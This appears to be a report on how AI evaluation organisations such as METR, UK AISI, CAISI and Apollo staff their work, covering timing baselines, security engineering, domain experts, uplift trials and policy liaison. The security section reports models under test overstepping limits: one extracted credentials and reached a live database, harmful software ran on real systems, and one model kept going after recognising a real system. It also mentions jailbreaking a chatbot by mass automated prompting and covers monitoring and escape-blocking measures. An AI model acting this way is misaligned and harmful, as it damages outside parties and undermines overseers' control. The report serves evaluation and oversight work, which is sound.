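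METR was short of capacity elsewhere too. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may publish time horizons late or skip a model, and in early 2026 it was "investing heavily in hiring". A shortage of people is therefore a likely explanation for the gap, but not the only one. The new set was close to its limit by February, so METR may have preferred to spend its time on harder tasks rather than on measuring ones that models would soon outgrow.

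Measured times also depend on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in a familiar job. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives a reason the times could be too short, which is that METR counts only successful attempts and so leaves out slower people who might have finished with more time. Both points can be right because they compare the model with different people. The report should say whether the model matched a newly hired contractor, an average professional or someone who knows the project well.

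METR put a specific person in charge of recruiting contractors, advertising in an early recruitment post for a "Human Data Lead" to find and manage them. The April 2025 list placed that job under operations and put a machine-learning engineer for the "human data pipeline" under research. This split is sensible because operations staff can find people, pay them and keep to a schedule, but a researcher has to define "skilled" and decide which attempts count. Operations staff working alone may fill the places with whoever is available, and leaving everything to research will take up scientists' time with administrative work such as chasing invoices.

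Building tasks also requires management. In 2024, METR sought a manager who could lead engineers in producing sets of tasks and agree with other teams and outside partners on what to build. METR's *Task Development Engineer*, a contract role from August 2026, combines writing difficult tasks, checking that they are solvable, and baselining and scoring tasks in the contractor's own field. Combining these jobs can save a small team time, but the person who wrote a task shouldn't also be the one timed to set its human baseline. Their time would be too short because they already know where the difficulty lies, and the model would look less capable than it is.

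### Why security engineers joined evaluation teams

In 2024, METR listed working out how to oversee or isolate its agents among the projects that a general engineer might take on. By October 2026, it was advertising for a specialist. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* asks for at least seven years' experience in security engineering, software development or similar work. The recruit will build the boundaries around agents that may run for several days, and control what both staff and agents can access. The engineer must guard against outside thieves and the models being tested, because METR expects "increasingly intense pressure from external actors and internal agents".

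The incidents of summer 2026 show why this became a job of its own. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three cases of unauthorised access, involving six runs, which it disclosed on 30 July. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and gained access to a working database with several hundred rows of data. In another, harmful software ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

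Six runs out of 141,006 is a tiny share, but one was enough to harm an outside company. A scientist can often tolerate a fault that affects one run in 20,000 because it barely changes the average score, but a security engineer has to prevent it. This is a good reason to employ someone whose main concern isn't the score.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This description suits the company, since a faulty setting is less alarming than a badly behaved model, but the missing internet barrier supports it. The models' behaviour still matters, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on, while a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. Security staff can close the connection, but researchers need to find out why only one of the models stopped.

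The earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complains that the incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The second claim is hard to prove, but the timing supports the concern. Once Anthropic started looking, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and all three incidents by the next. The evidence was in its records, so the problem was most likely that nobody had the job of checking them promptly.

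On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own cyber testing. It reported 19 such actions across 122 runs. Because a single run can contain several actions, these totals don't show how many runs went wrong. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a check for accidental connections would not have prevented the actions.

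The two cases call for different security work. Anthropic needed someone to test, before the runs began, whether the environment was closed, while AISI needed someone to set firm limits on what a connected model could do and to watch it. A team that runs both kinds of test needs both skills. AISI's case also shows that an evaluator with more than 100 technical staff can still have such an incident.

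Developers responded partly with automatic monitoring. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused some training while it installed live monitoring and strengthened its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

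An alert is useful only if someone can respond to it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A team of ten can't spare that many people. It could run its riskiest tests only during working hours, or let the system stop a run automatically and investigate in the morning. Automatic stopping suits tests that last several days, provided the engineers can resume a paused run without affecting the validity of the result.

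Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune reports that the moves began in April, so they weren't a response to the July discoveries. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes them as temporary and part of an earlier companywide effort. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* mentions them alongside the August changes, which could make them look like a response to the discoveries. Not all 150 engineers worked on evaluations, but the group was more than four times the size of METR's known staff, which shows how much help an in-house team can borrow in an emergency.

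Outside evaluators can't borrow on that scale, but they now face stricter requirements. According to eSecurity Planet, anyone testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must use a strengthened environment with no internet access by default, check its isolation before every evaluation, define clear limits and monitor the model continuously. An evaluator without security staff may therefore lose access to the models it most wants to test. If an evaluator runs a campaign every two weeks, the isolation checks alone would be a regular part of someone's job.

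METR is placing its security engineer in the platform team, where the engineer can fix code as well as report faults. But that team also has to keep evaluations running on time, so the security engineer should have written authority to stop a run without the campaign leader's permission, and a manager to appeal to if someone restarts it.

### Signs that the balance is wrong

Slow campaigns are the easiest problem to see, but the cause may not be a lack of engineers. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon test should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. A team should record how the time is spent before it recruits. It needs an infrastructure engineer if it loses most of the time to restarts, but adding one when finished runs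 are waiting to be read will only make the backlog grow faster.

A test that only its author can run is another warning sign. The team can check by asking a colleague to repeat an old evaluation from the written instructions. METR did a larger version of this when it moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. It ran five models on the same tasks in both systems and found mostly small differences. The work also exposed faults in the tasks. For the new set, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat. If a team never finds such faults, it is probably because nobody has time to look for them.

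Evaluators can't repeat some tests because the developer has withdrawn the model, which was one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier results. Engineers can save the settings and transcripts from a test while the model is still available.

Weak elicitation is harder to notice, because the score alone doesn't reveal it. In METR's comparison of two set-ups, OpenAI's o3 had an estimated time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria, the older one, and 78 minutes in Inspect. The ranges of uncertainty overlap widely, but o3 and GPT-4o both scored significantly higher in Vivaria when METR compared the set-ups task by task, and METR thinks Vivaria drew out slightly stronger performance. A manager can test for weak elicitation by giving someone outside the project two days to raise the score. If that person succeeds easily, the team has too few people with experience of getting models to perform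 well, or it gives them too little time.

An unsafe test environment may produce no warning. Two of the three organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing when the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Someone judging a team should therefore ask who last checked the environment's isolation, what that person tried, and who can stop a run at night. If the evaluator leaves all of this to the contractor that supplied the environment, it is relying on the kind of arrangement that failed at Anthropic.

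## Domain experts: when to employ, borrow or contract them

In a May 2026 demonstration, four experts at UK AISI got a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon by sending it thousands of automated prompts until it stopped refusing, according to The New York Times. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is a computer scientist, and getting past a safeguard is largely a machine-learning skill. But it takes a microbiologist to judge whether the instructions would work, because to anyone else, instructions that would fail can look just as alarming.

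### What a domain expert adds

A model's mistakes are hard to spot without training in the field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, and about half of the novices had help from AI models. In one task, the models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. A machine-learning researcher with no knowledge of biology could easily have missed the same errors when grading the models' answers.

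Domain experts also choose tasks that are relevant to real threats. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026), an advert for a post at CAISI, lists duties that include matching tests to the methods of real attackers and to serious threats against critical infrastructure.

The most senior applicants for that post had to be able to explain the "so what" of a technical finding to officials. The biology trial shows why this is difficult. Models had already beaten experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but access to them didn't make novices significantly more likely to finish the core tasks. Even participants with AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource. An official who saw only the written scores could have concluded that a novice with a chatbot was close to doing an expert's work, but a biologist would have asked how much of that work depends on skills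 that are hard to learn from text.

Experts' predictions still need testing. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it. An evaluator should therefore ask a domain expert which step is most likely to stop an attacker, then test that prediction.

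### Which employers hire them

Under its previous name, CAISI advertised for a staff biologist to design and run chemical and biological tests of language models, work with other agencies and advise the centre's leaders. NIST required applicants to have at least a year's experience of evaluating AI systems for chemical or biological risks. That excluded even a virologist with twenty years of laboratory experience who had never evaluated an AI system, so most eligible people probably already worked for evaluators, developers or their contractors. A founder could choose from more candidates by hiring specialists without AI evaluation experience and pairing them with a research scientist for the first few campaigns.

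CAISI also wanted a specialist in AI models built for biology, which scientists use to model or design molecules. NIST expected this person to adapt such models for testing, assemble reference data, build software and calculate the uncertainty of the results. Most of that is machine-learning work, so the recruit had to be both a researcher and a domain expert. Someone who writes excellent questions for a chatbot may not know how to test a model that outputs molecules.

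Applicants for the cyber post needed a year of offensive security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or taking software apart to see how it operates. NIST's definition of suitable experience didn't mention AI, so CAISI could recruit from the much larger security profession. But both this post and the biologist's required a current top-secret clearance, which would have ruled out many otherwise suitable people.

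Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised in June 2026 for someone to run its chemical and biological research programme. According to a job-board summary, the recruit would turn vague technical questions into workable projects, track progress and manage technical contacts across government. CAISI expected its biologist to do much of this coordination as well as the science. Having a separate manager should leave AISI's scientists more time for testing, but a small team may not be able to afford one.

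METR's own researchers are the experts on its main subject. Apollo couldn't hire a veteran of another profession to study scheming, because no other profession has studied it in AI systems. Both organisations therefore avoid a lot of recruitment, but nobody from another field is likely to challenge their assumptions.

METR sometimes works outside its field. Luca Righetti of METR was one of the two senior authors on the biology trial. Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial and employed ten of the other eleven authors, so METR could contribute to a laboratory study without having a laboratory.

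### How developers use contractors

Developers publish little about how they divide this work between employees and contractors, but some arrangements are public. Anthropic, for example, used a test environment from Irregular for its cyber evaluations. Building a realistic network is specialist work that a contractor can presumably reuse for several clients. The developer still has to decide whether a result crosses one of its safety thresholds. Each side also has to check the other's work, as Anthropic and Irregular's misunderstanding about internet access showed.

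A contractor can also supply far more attackers than a developer could employ. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI companies and, according to a press release, has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, though that figure doesn't show how many are active. Gray Swan's challenges involve tricking models, so most of the red-teamers probably aren't biologists. If they get past a biological safeguard, someone else will have to judge whether the model's answers are dangerous.

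Gray Swan distinguishes this private work from its public evaluations, which it funds itself and keeps full editorial control over. Anyone relying on a contractor's result should ask who paid for it and who could change the report. An evaluation can be technically sound even if the client controls publication, but the client may withhold unfavourable ones.

Developers can also support a study through an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a representative on the biology trial's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, but the board approved publication, so an industry representative had some say in whether the results were published. This is still more independent than a developer testing its own product, and a future trial could be more independent by leaving funders out of the publication decision.

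### Building a cyber range

A cyber range is an artificial computer network on which people or models can carry out attacks safely. AISI has one that imitates a corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The New York Times reports that a skilled human would usually need 20 hours and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster.

To build a range like this, a team needs an offensive security specialist to choose the steps and put them in a plausible order. Each step should give the attacker something that helps with the next, or the range becomes a set of separate puzzles. Engineers then build the machines and make sure the environment resets properly between runs, while security staff check that the model can't escape the environment. A second specialist, who hasn't seen the design, should attempt the attack to find steps that are impossible or much easier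 than intended.

Establishing the 20-hour figure also requires a specialist. If it is an expert's estimate, it may be wrong by a large factor. Timing people on the task would be cheap compared with building the range. Five attempts of 20 hours each, at an illustrative $150 an hour, would cost $15,000. As with METR's baselines, finding the people would be harder than paying them. NIST has noted that many evaluations lack relevant human baselines, and they are easy to skip when a test is this long.

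The specialist also has to explain what the cyber range leaves out. If nobody is defending the artificial network, a model can succeed with conspicuous activity that a real security team would have caught. A good report would include this caveat next to the score, because an official is likely to picture a defended company.

### Running a laboratory trial

The biology trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Of the 153 novices, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked without technical instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Such a trial requires many different people, as the methods section and author list show.

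| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the study | Ten authors from Active Site, one from METR and one independent |
| Assigning participants to groups at random | An independent statistician |
| Collecting samples | Two coordinators who knew the groups but took no part in design, assessment or analysis |
| Assessing samples | Staff who didn't know which group each sample came from |
| Deciding who had attended enough sessions | An independent committee of three |
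| Approving the ethics of the trial | An outside review board |
| Advising on the design and approving publication | A board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security |

Much of this work involves keeping assessors from learning which group a participant was in. This is routine in medicine, but machine-learning researchers rarely need to do it, so an evaluator's team should include someone who has run trials with people, though not necessarily a biologist.

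Biologists had to be available throughout because the plan changed along the way. On the second day, the team added an easier standard for the first task because few participants were passing it. After the trial, but before anyone knew which group had done better, it lowered the success threshold for another task because the supplied materials limited what participants could produce. Judging whether the original threshold was realistic requires a biologist, although a statistician can judge whether the timing of such a change is fair.

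Trials like this are also expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000, or 4.5% of CAISSI's regular annual budget. The organisers also had to pay staff, equip a laboratory and supply materials.

These trials are also slow. Participants got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, almost six months after the final session. No developer could wait for such a trial before every release. The trials are mainly useful for showing how far the quicker written tests can be trusted.

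The trial's result is also hard to interpret. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the success rate on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as high with AI, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter lower to 2.6 times as high.

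An official who hears "no significant difference" may therefore think the trial showed that AI gave no help, when it was too small to rule out moderate help. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools could help novices more. Someone who understands both the biology and the statistics should be at the briefing, or at least on call.

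### Measuring persuasion

UK AISI and researchers at Oxford studied persuasion. The New York Times reports that AISI published a study in 2025 which found that chatbots can swing people's political opinions. The newspaper doesn't describe who worked on it, but the staff such a study needs depend largely on its research question, and persuasion calls for social scientists.

A survey specialist has to word the questions so that they measure what people think without hinting at the answer the researchers expect. Another social scientist has to decide who should take part and what the comparison group should do. For example, that group could talk to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics, so that any difference between the groups comes from the argument, not the conversation itself. A statistician then works out how many people to recruit, which may be thousands if the expected change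 in opinion is small.

In persuasion studies, machine-learning researchers still handle the elicitation, which means making the model as persuasive as possible. The team also needs fact-checkers, because the model might persuade participants with false claims, and someone should correct those claims before the participants leave.

Participants can do all this online, so a persuasion study doesn't need a laboratory and can recruit many more people than the biology trial did. A university is a sensible partner for an evaluator that runs one or two such studies a year, because it can provide social scientists for a few months and usually has an ethics board. The evaluator should agree in advance when the academics may publish, because they will expect to publish and a government may want to delay.

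### Guidance for uplift studies

The biology trial was an uplift study, which NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, specifies should compare help from AI with a "status quo", such as using the internet. A domain expert has to define that status quo. The organisers blocked AI search summaries for the internet-only group. This made the comparison cleaner, but many people now see such summaries whenever they search. The trial therefore estimated what AI adds to internet use without AI, which may differ from what a new model adds to the tools people already have.

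*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in software engineering, economics, health sciences and psychology, and an evaluator could recruit its trial specialist from any of these fields. Hiring from within AI evaluation will be harder, because few people have run a large uplift study. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems with such studies. Two of the co-authors, Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, had also worked on the biology trial.

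Paskov and colleagues describe some emerging solutions, including standard task libraries and evaluation systems with numbered versions. These would let a new team repeat an earlier study with a newer model without first designing tasks. They would also help an evaluator keep some of an expert's knowledge after the expert leaves.

CAISSI is now working on its own guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" means super intelligence. The draft is separate from the one on automated benchmarks that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced in January. A team planning an uplift study should ask its trial specialist to read the new draft, but the final version may differ.

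### Employing, seconding or contracting

An evaluator can employ a domain expert, contract one for a particular job, or borrow one through a secondment, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed period. The table lists the usual advantages and drawbacks of each, though a good agreement can change some of them.

| Arrangement | Speed | Secrecy | Cost | Who keeps the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
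| Employ | Slow to recruit, then available at once | Easiest to control | High if the work is occasional | The evaluator |
| Second | Depends on the lending organisation | Good for classified work | Low if the lender pays the salary | Both, but the expert eventually leaves |
| Contract | Fast once an agreement exists | More people and computers hold the secrets | Low for short jobs | Mostly the contractor |

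Whether it is cheaper to employ or contract an expert depends mainly on how often the team needs them. If an employee costs $250,000 a year and a contractor charges $200 an hour, the contractor is cheaper for up to 1,250 hours a year, or about 31 full working weeks. At $400 an hour, the limit falls to just under 16 weeks. A team should employ a specialist for monthly tests of cyber abilities, but not for a single persuasion study.

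Secrecy can matter more than cost in chemical and biological work. A detailed scoring guide must describe correct answers, so a better guide would also be more useful to an attacker. Employees or cleared secondees should write the most sensitive guides and keep them on the evaluator's own systems. Contractors can write tasks on harmless laboratory skills, and they can often build a test environment without seeing the scoring method.

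A government institute can borrow people who already work with classified information, which gives it an advantage. AISI draws some of its staff from Britain's intelligence agencies, although that doesn't show how many are on loan. An expert from such an agency may know which methods real attackers use but be unable to explain the evidence to colleagues. The evaluator should have a second person with clearance review the expert's choices, because otherwise the rest of the team will have to take them on trust.

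Secondments carry two other risks. The lending agency may want its expert back in a crisis, which is also when ministers will want the evaluator's advice. The two organisations may also disagree about what to do with a finding. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the evaluator will probably want to report it so it can be fixed, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret. The secondment agreement should specify who decides in such cases.

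Contractors are quickest to bring in when the evaluator has already agreed terms with them and completed their security checks. Otherwise, the paperwork alone could take up most of a three-week testing window. An evaluator can pay a few specialists a small retainer to be available at short notice, and give each of them a practice task before a real campaign.

To keep the knowledge, the evaluator should use the contract to require the contractor to hand over the tasks, scoring guides and code, along with notes on which designs failed and why. Before the final payment, one of the evaluator's own staff should run the test without the contractor's help. If the contractor insists on keeping the environment because it sells the same one to other clients, the evaluator should at least get the right to inspect it and reuse it on later models.

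A team with a permanent mandate in biology or cyber should employ at least one expert in that field, even if contractors do most of the work. A machine-learning researcher can check that a contractor's software runs, but may not notice that the attack it simulates makes no sense. The staff expert can also check the grading by asking two outside specialists to mark the same fifty answers separately. If their marks often differ, the scoring guide is probably unclear, or the question has no agreed answer and shouldn't be in the test.

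## Policy staff and managers of relations with developers

"Policy" staff at an evaluator may do any of three jobs. Some negotiate and maintain agreements with developers, and some turn test results into advice for officials. Others research rules and institutions, for example by asking whether a law on AI products also covers models that only a developer's own staff can use. This research takes different skills from liaison work, and someone good at it may never have negotiated a contract.

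| Employer | Manages agreements with developers | Advises officials | Researches rules and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Partnerships team | Mainly Frontier Assessment, also Applied Systems | Partnerships, through guidelines and standards |
| UK AISI | Not stated | Probably policy and strategy staff, with researchers | Not stated |
| METR | Chris Painter, president | Chris Painter | Policy staff |
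| Apollo | Not stated | Governance team | Governance team |

### Managing agreements

CAISSI has the clearest job description for this work. When it was still called CAISI, it advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with AI companies. Applicants needed a degree in a behavioural or social science, or equivalent experience. They also needed at least a year of senior work that included negotiating formal partnerships, overseeing the drafting of legal documents and building consensus on controversial technical matters. CAISI didn't ask for machine learning experience, so a research scientist would still have to join the negotiations.

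The same manager would also deliver technical guidelines for the industry. Someone who talks to developers every week will know which guidelines they could follow, but may hesitate to recommend a practice that an important partner dislikes. That hesitation does limited harm because the guidelines are voluntary, but a colleague who doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation could still decide the disputed points.

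Managing relations with developers is a large part of CAISI's purpose. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Lutnick has made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Companies will presumably bring it questions about tests that other agencies run, so the manager of these relations needs time for those as well as for CAISI's own agreements.

As METR's president, Painter can commit the organisation during a meeting, and a developer's executives are likely to return his calls. But if he manages most of the relationships with developers himself, METR could lose years of context when he leaves or falls ill. A second employee should attend important meetings and record what each side promised.

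Apollo Research says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. It then advertised for a legal and compliance manager, with a January 2026 deadline, and described the post as its first full-time legal hire. Nobody on its July 2026 team list has a legal title. A new evaluator can therefore probably start with outside lawyers, although an agreement to embed staff at a developer for months needs more legal work than one for a short test through an interface.

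Apollo's negotiators also have to agree a price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the company generally asks for fair market payment from the organisations it works for. METR's negotiators don't negotiate a price, but they still need to ask for free computing and the developer's staff time.

Each developer needs someone to arrange testing by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, depending on the model, its use, the risk and the outsiders' qualifications. Some assessments check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. For these, the person arranging the assessment must involve the in-house evaluators and provide their records. In other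 assessments, the outsiders use independent methods, so they mainly need a working model and an engineer to fix access problems.

Having "partnerships" in a job title doesn't necessarily mean that someone arranges evaluators' access to models. A partnerships manager does this at CAISSI, but the title can also cover state policy work. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer to run policy and partnerships in the Northeast and Caulder Harvill-Childs to do similar work in the Southeast. Both jobs concern state policy, and OpenAI's strategy is to encourage large states to adopt similar AI rules. An evaluator should ask each developer at the start who can approve access, and who can do so when that person is away.

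### Advising officials and studying rules

UK AISI's policy and strategy staff include people from the Prime Minister's office and the national security community. People with these backgrounds should know when a minister will decide and how much detail the minister will read, and they may also know how to handle classified results. However, their previous jobs don't show what they do now, and AISI doesn't say on its "About" page which of them deal with developers.

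Because AISI also informs allied governments, its liaison staff should agree with each developer on which governments may see evaluation results. If they wait until a model turns out to be dangerous, lawyers could still be arguing over permission to share the results when the allies need the warning.

METR's policy staff work on the safety policies that AI companies write. According to a 2025 profile on METR's website, for example, Jide Alaga works to strengthen policies for managing national security risks from advanced AI. He has a degree in political science and came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Staff who have studied many companies' safety policies also help with METR's assessments, because they are more likely to notice when a company's argument skips a step that others include.

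Apollo combines advice and research in one team, which had four people in July 2026: Chief Governance Officer Charlotte Stix and three researchers. Stix led the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the team contributed a chapter to a legal commentary on how the EU's AI Act applies to models that companies use internally, according to Apollo Research.

The team also briefs governments. Apollo Research says in a recruitment advert, *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)*, that it regularly receives requests to brief officials in Europe and America, including congressional committees and the intelligence community. It writes some papers only for decision-makers. Outsiders can't judge those papers, so anyone assessing the team would need to ask the officials who receive them whether they were useful.

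Because Apollo's researchers also brief officials, they learn which questions officials are struggling with. But officials usually want an answer within a week, while a long legal analysis can wait, so briefings may crowd out the research. A team of four could protect the research by taking turns handling urgent requests.

### Apollo's Washington office

In May 2026, Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June because US officials were showing more interest in its work. Staff there would explain scheming and loss of control to officials and help develop policy, particularly on government purchasing and national security.

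It is unclear whether the Washington office opened. Apollo's July description of its year mentions the San Francisco office but not one in Washington, and the November list of Apollo's announcements doesn't include an opening. In late November, Apollo's careers page, *We're hiring*, stated that most staff were based in London or San Francisco, so one or two people could have been working in Washington. But Apollo announced the San Francisco office when only three people worked there, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that the Washington plan was delayed or changed.

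It is also unclear who would work there. The obvious candidate is the person Apollo Research sought in its November 2025 advert for a *US/NatSec Specialist*, a Washington post paying $150,000 to $240,000. The recruit would build relationships with the administration and the intelligence and defence agencies, write policy memos and prepare Apollo's leaders for meetings. Apollo wanted at least six years' professional experience, including three focused on American intelligence or defence. Nobody on the July team list has that title.

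The advert was still on a job board in April 2026, but Apollo may have filled the post. An official who wants a briefing should ask Apollo who would give it and whether that person can discuss classified material. Apollo asked for applicants who had previously held a security clearance, which may no longer be valid.

### Should researchers brief officials themselves?

CAISI expects its researchers to do some of the briefing. Its Frontier Assessment job advert listed briefing as one of five duties, but the specialised experience required was all in machine learning, software and technical projects. Applicants also had to show general skill in oral communication, as they did for all positions of this type. A manager hiring for such a post could ask each candidate to explain one of their own results to someone outside the field, since a good publication record won't show whether they can.

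A researcher who ran the test can answer an unexpected question on the spot. If an official asks whether the model would still have succeeded against an alert defender, the researcher knows whether anyone tried that. A liaison may have to promise an answer later, which may come after the meeting where it was needed. Briefing officials can also help researchers improve the tests, because they hear directly which results officials can't use.

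Separate policy staff spare researchers a lot of preparation and follow-up. They also get to know officials over several years, so they know which department should hear about a finding first. They may be more willing to admit that a test has weaknesses, since they didn't spend months building it.

Hiring a liaison to handle briefings, rather than leaving them to researchers, makes little difference to costs. If ten researchers each spend half a day a week on briefings, the team loses five working days a week, the equivalent of one full-time post. A liaison could take over much of that work for about the same money, but the researchers would still have to explain their findings to the liaison.

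METR sent Painter, whose work is mainly policy, to a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September 2026, while Apollo sent its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Painter told senators that AI agents could complete tasks that take human experts days, and often worked too fast for people to supervise in detail. These points are clear, and a policy specialist can explain them well to legislators.

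In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. A senator might ask what "leads" means and who measured it. Anyone who presents such a figure needs to have read the method behind it, particularly when the figure comes from a company the evaluator may be assessing.

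In their testimony, Painter also recommended that companies and the government disclose more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and Hobbhahn proposed four steps. Evaluators have good reason to offer advice, but a senator who dislikes the advice may start to distrust the measurements. Presenting the findings separately makes it easier to accept them without accepting the advice.

Most teams do best when a liaison organises the briefing and explains the decision at stake, and a scientist from the evaluation presents the evidence. A team of ten can do this with one liaison, who also manages the agreements with developers. It probably doesn't need a governance researcher unless its mandate includes advising on rules. A larger institute should assign policy work and developer relations to different people once one person regularly has to choose between a developer's deadline and a minister's.

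### Findings that nobody acts on

Apollo fears that developers will give evaluators' findings little weight. The evidence is mixed, since developers have reported vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their models. In government, the closest thing to a documented case of findings being given little weight is the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, in which political rivalries seem to have mattered more than CAISI's tests. But there is no public record of decision-makers ignoring a specific warning from CAISI.

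Several senators at the September hearing supported Painter's call for more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Legislators may still act on the evidence, though the hearing shows that even a well-received briefing may change nothing for some time.

A liaison can help the team tell whether a response is late or isn't coming. Before the tests begin, the liaison should ask the official which decision the result could change and when that decision is due. If nobody can name a decision, the team may want to test something else. After the tests, the liaison can record who received the finding and ask for a written response by an agreed date. An evaluator that publishes its findings could include the response or report that it didn't receive one.

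### Agreements that limit publication

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restricted how many passages of its agents' reasoning METR could quote. In its pilot with Apollo, OpenAI may also limit the evidence Apollo can use in public to support its conclusions, according to UA.News, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can still publish its own conclusions, but readers may have to take some of them on trust.

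The person negotiating the agreement should give as much attention to the evidence as to the right to publish. A useful clause would let the evaluator say that it removed evidence, roughly what kind, and whether the conclusion depends on it. The negotiator could also ask for an independent reader who may see all the evidence and publicly confirm that it supports the report. A developer may refuse, but it is better to learn that before six people spend four months on the work.

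Evaluators restrict publication too. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. This rule is sensible for research that could help people misuse a model, but it can keep harmless results private because nobody finds time to argue for their release. Policy staff could review old projects twice a year and propose what to publish.

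### Softening results to keep access

A liaison whose job is to maintain good relations with a developer has a reason to tone down a harsh report, though so far there is no documented case of this at the organisations compared here. The closest evidence is METR's admission that worries about future access influenced its investigators at OpenAI, so researchers who deal directly with developers feel this pressure too.

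Separate liaison staff may protect the findings. If one employee is responsible for securing the next agreement with the developer, the scientists can concentrate on the evidence, provided that employee can't rewrite their conclusions. The liaison should be free to correct facts and remove confidential details, but a scientist should approve the final wording. The team should also record every change the developer requested and whether the team accepted it, so that a reviewer can see whether the requests gradually made the report milder.

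Financial rules deal with part of the problem. Apollo refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. CAISI required its partnerships manager to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Such a form can show that someone owns shares in a developer, but not that they hope for a job there or another contract next year. Managers can weaken those incentives by judging liaison staff on whether evaluators got the access and publication rights they needed, rather than on the number of agreements signed or how pleased the developers were.

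## Recruiting and keeping staff under each employer's rules

METR's lowest advertised salary for evaluation staff is about $90,000 above the most that UK AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders. AI companies offer far more than either. An evaluator with a smaller budget can still recruit good people, but it needs to know which candidates its rules exclude and which its selection process will probably overlook.

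### Pay and equity

The table shows advertised or reported annual pay for technical work, with the sources' own conversions into dollars.

| Employer and post | Pay | Date and source | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, evaluation staff | $285,548–$503,116 | Advert, March 2026 | None, as a nonprofit |
| METR, cloud engineer | $285,548–$428,581 | Advert, March 2026 | None, as a nonprofit |
| Apollo, evaluation scientist or engineer | £100,000–£200,000 ($135,000–$270,000) | Undated advert, now closed | Not mentioned |
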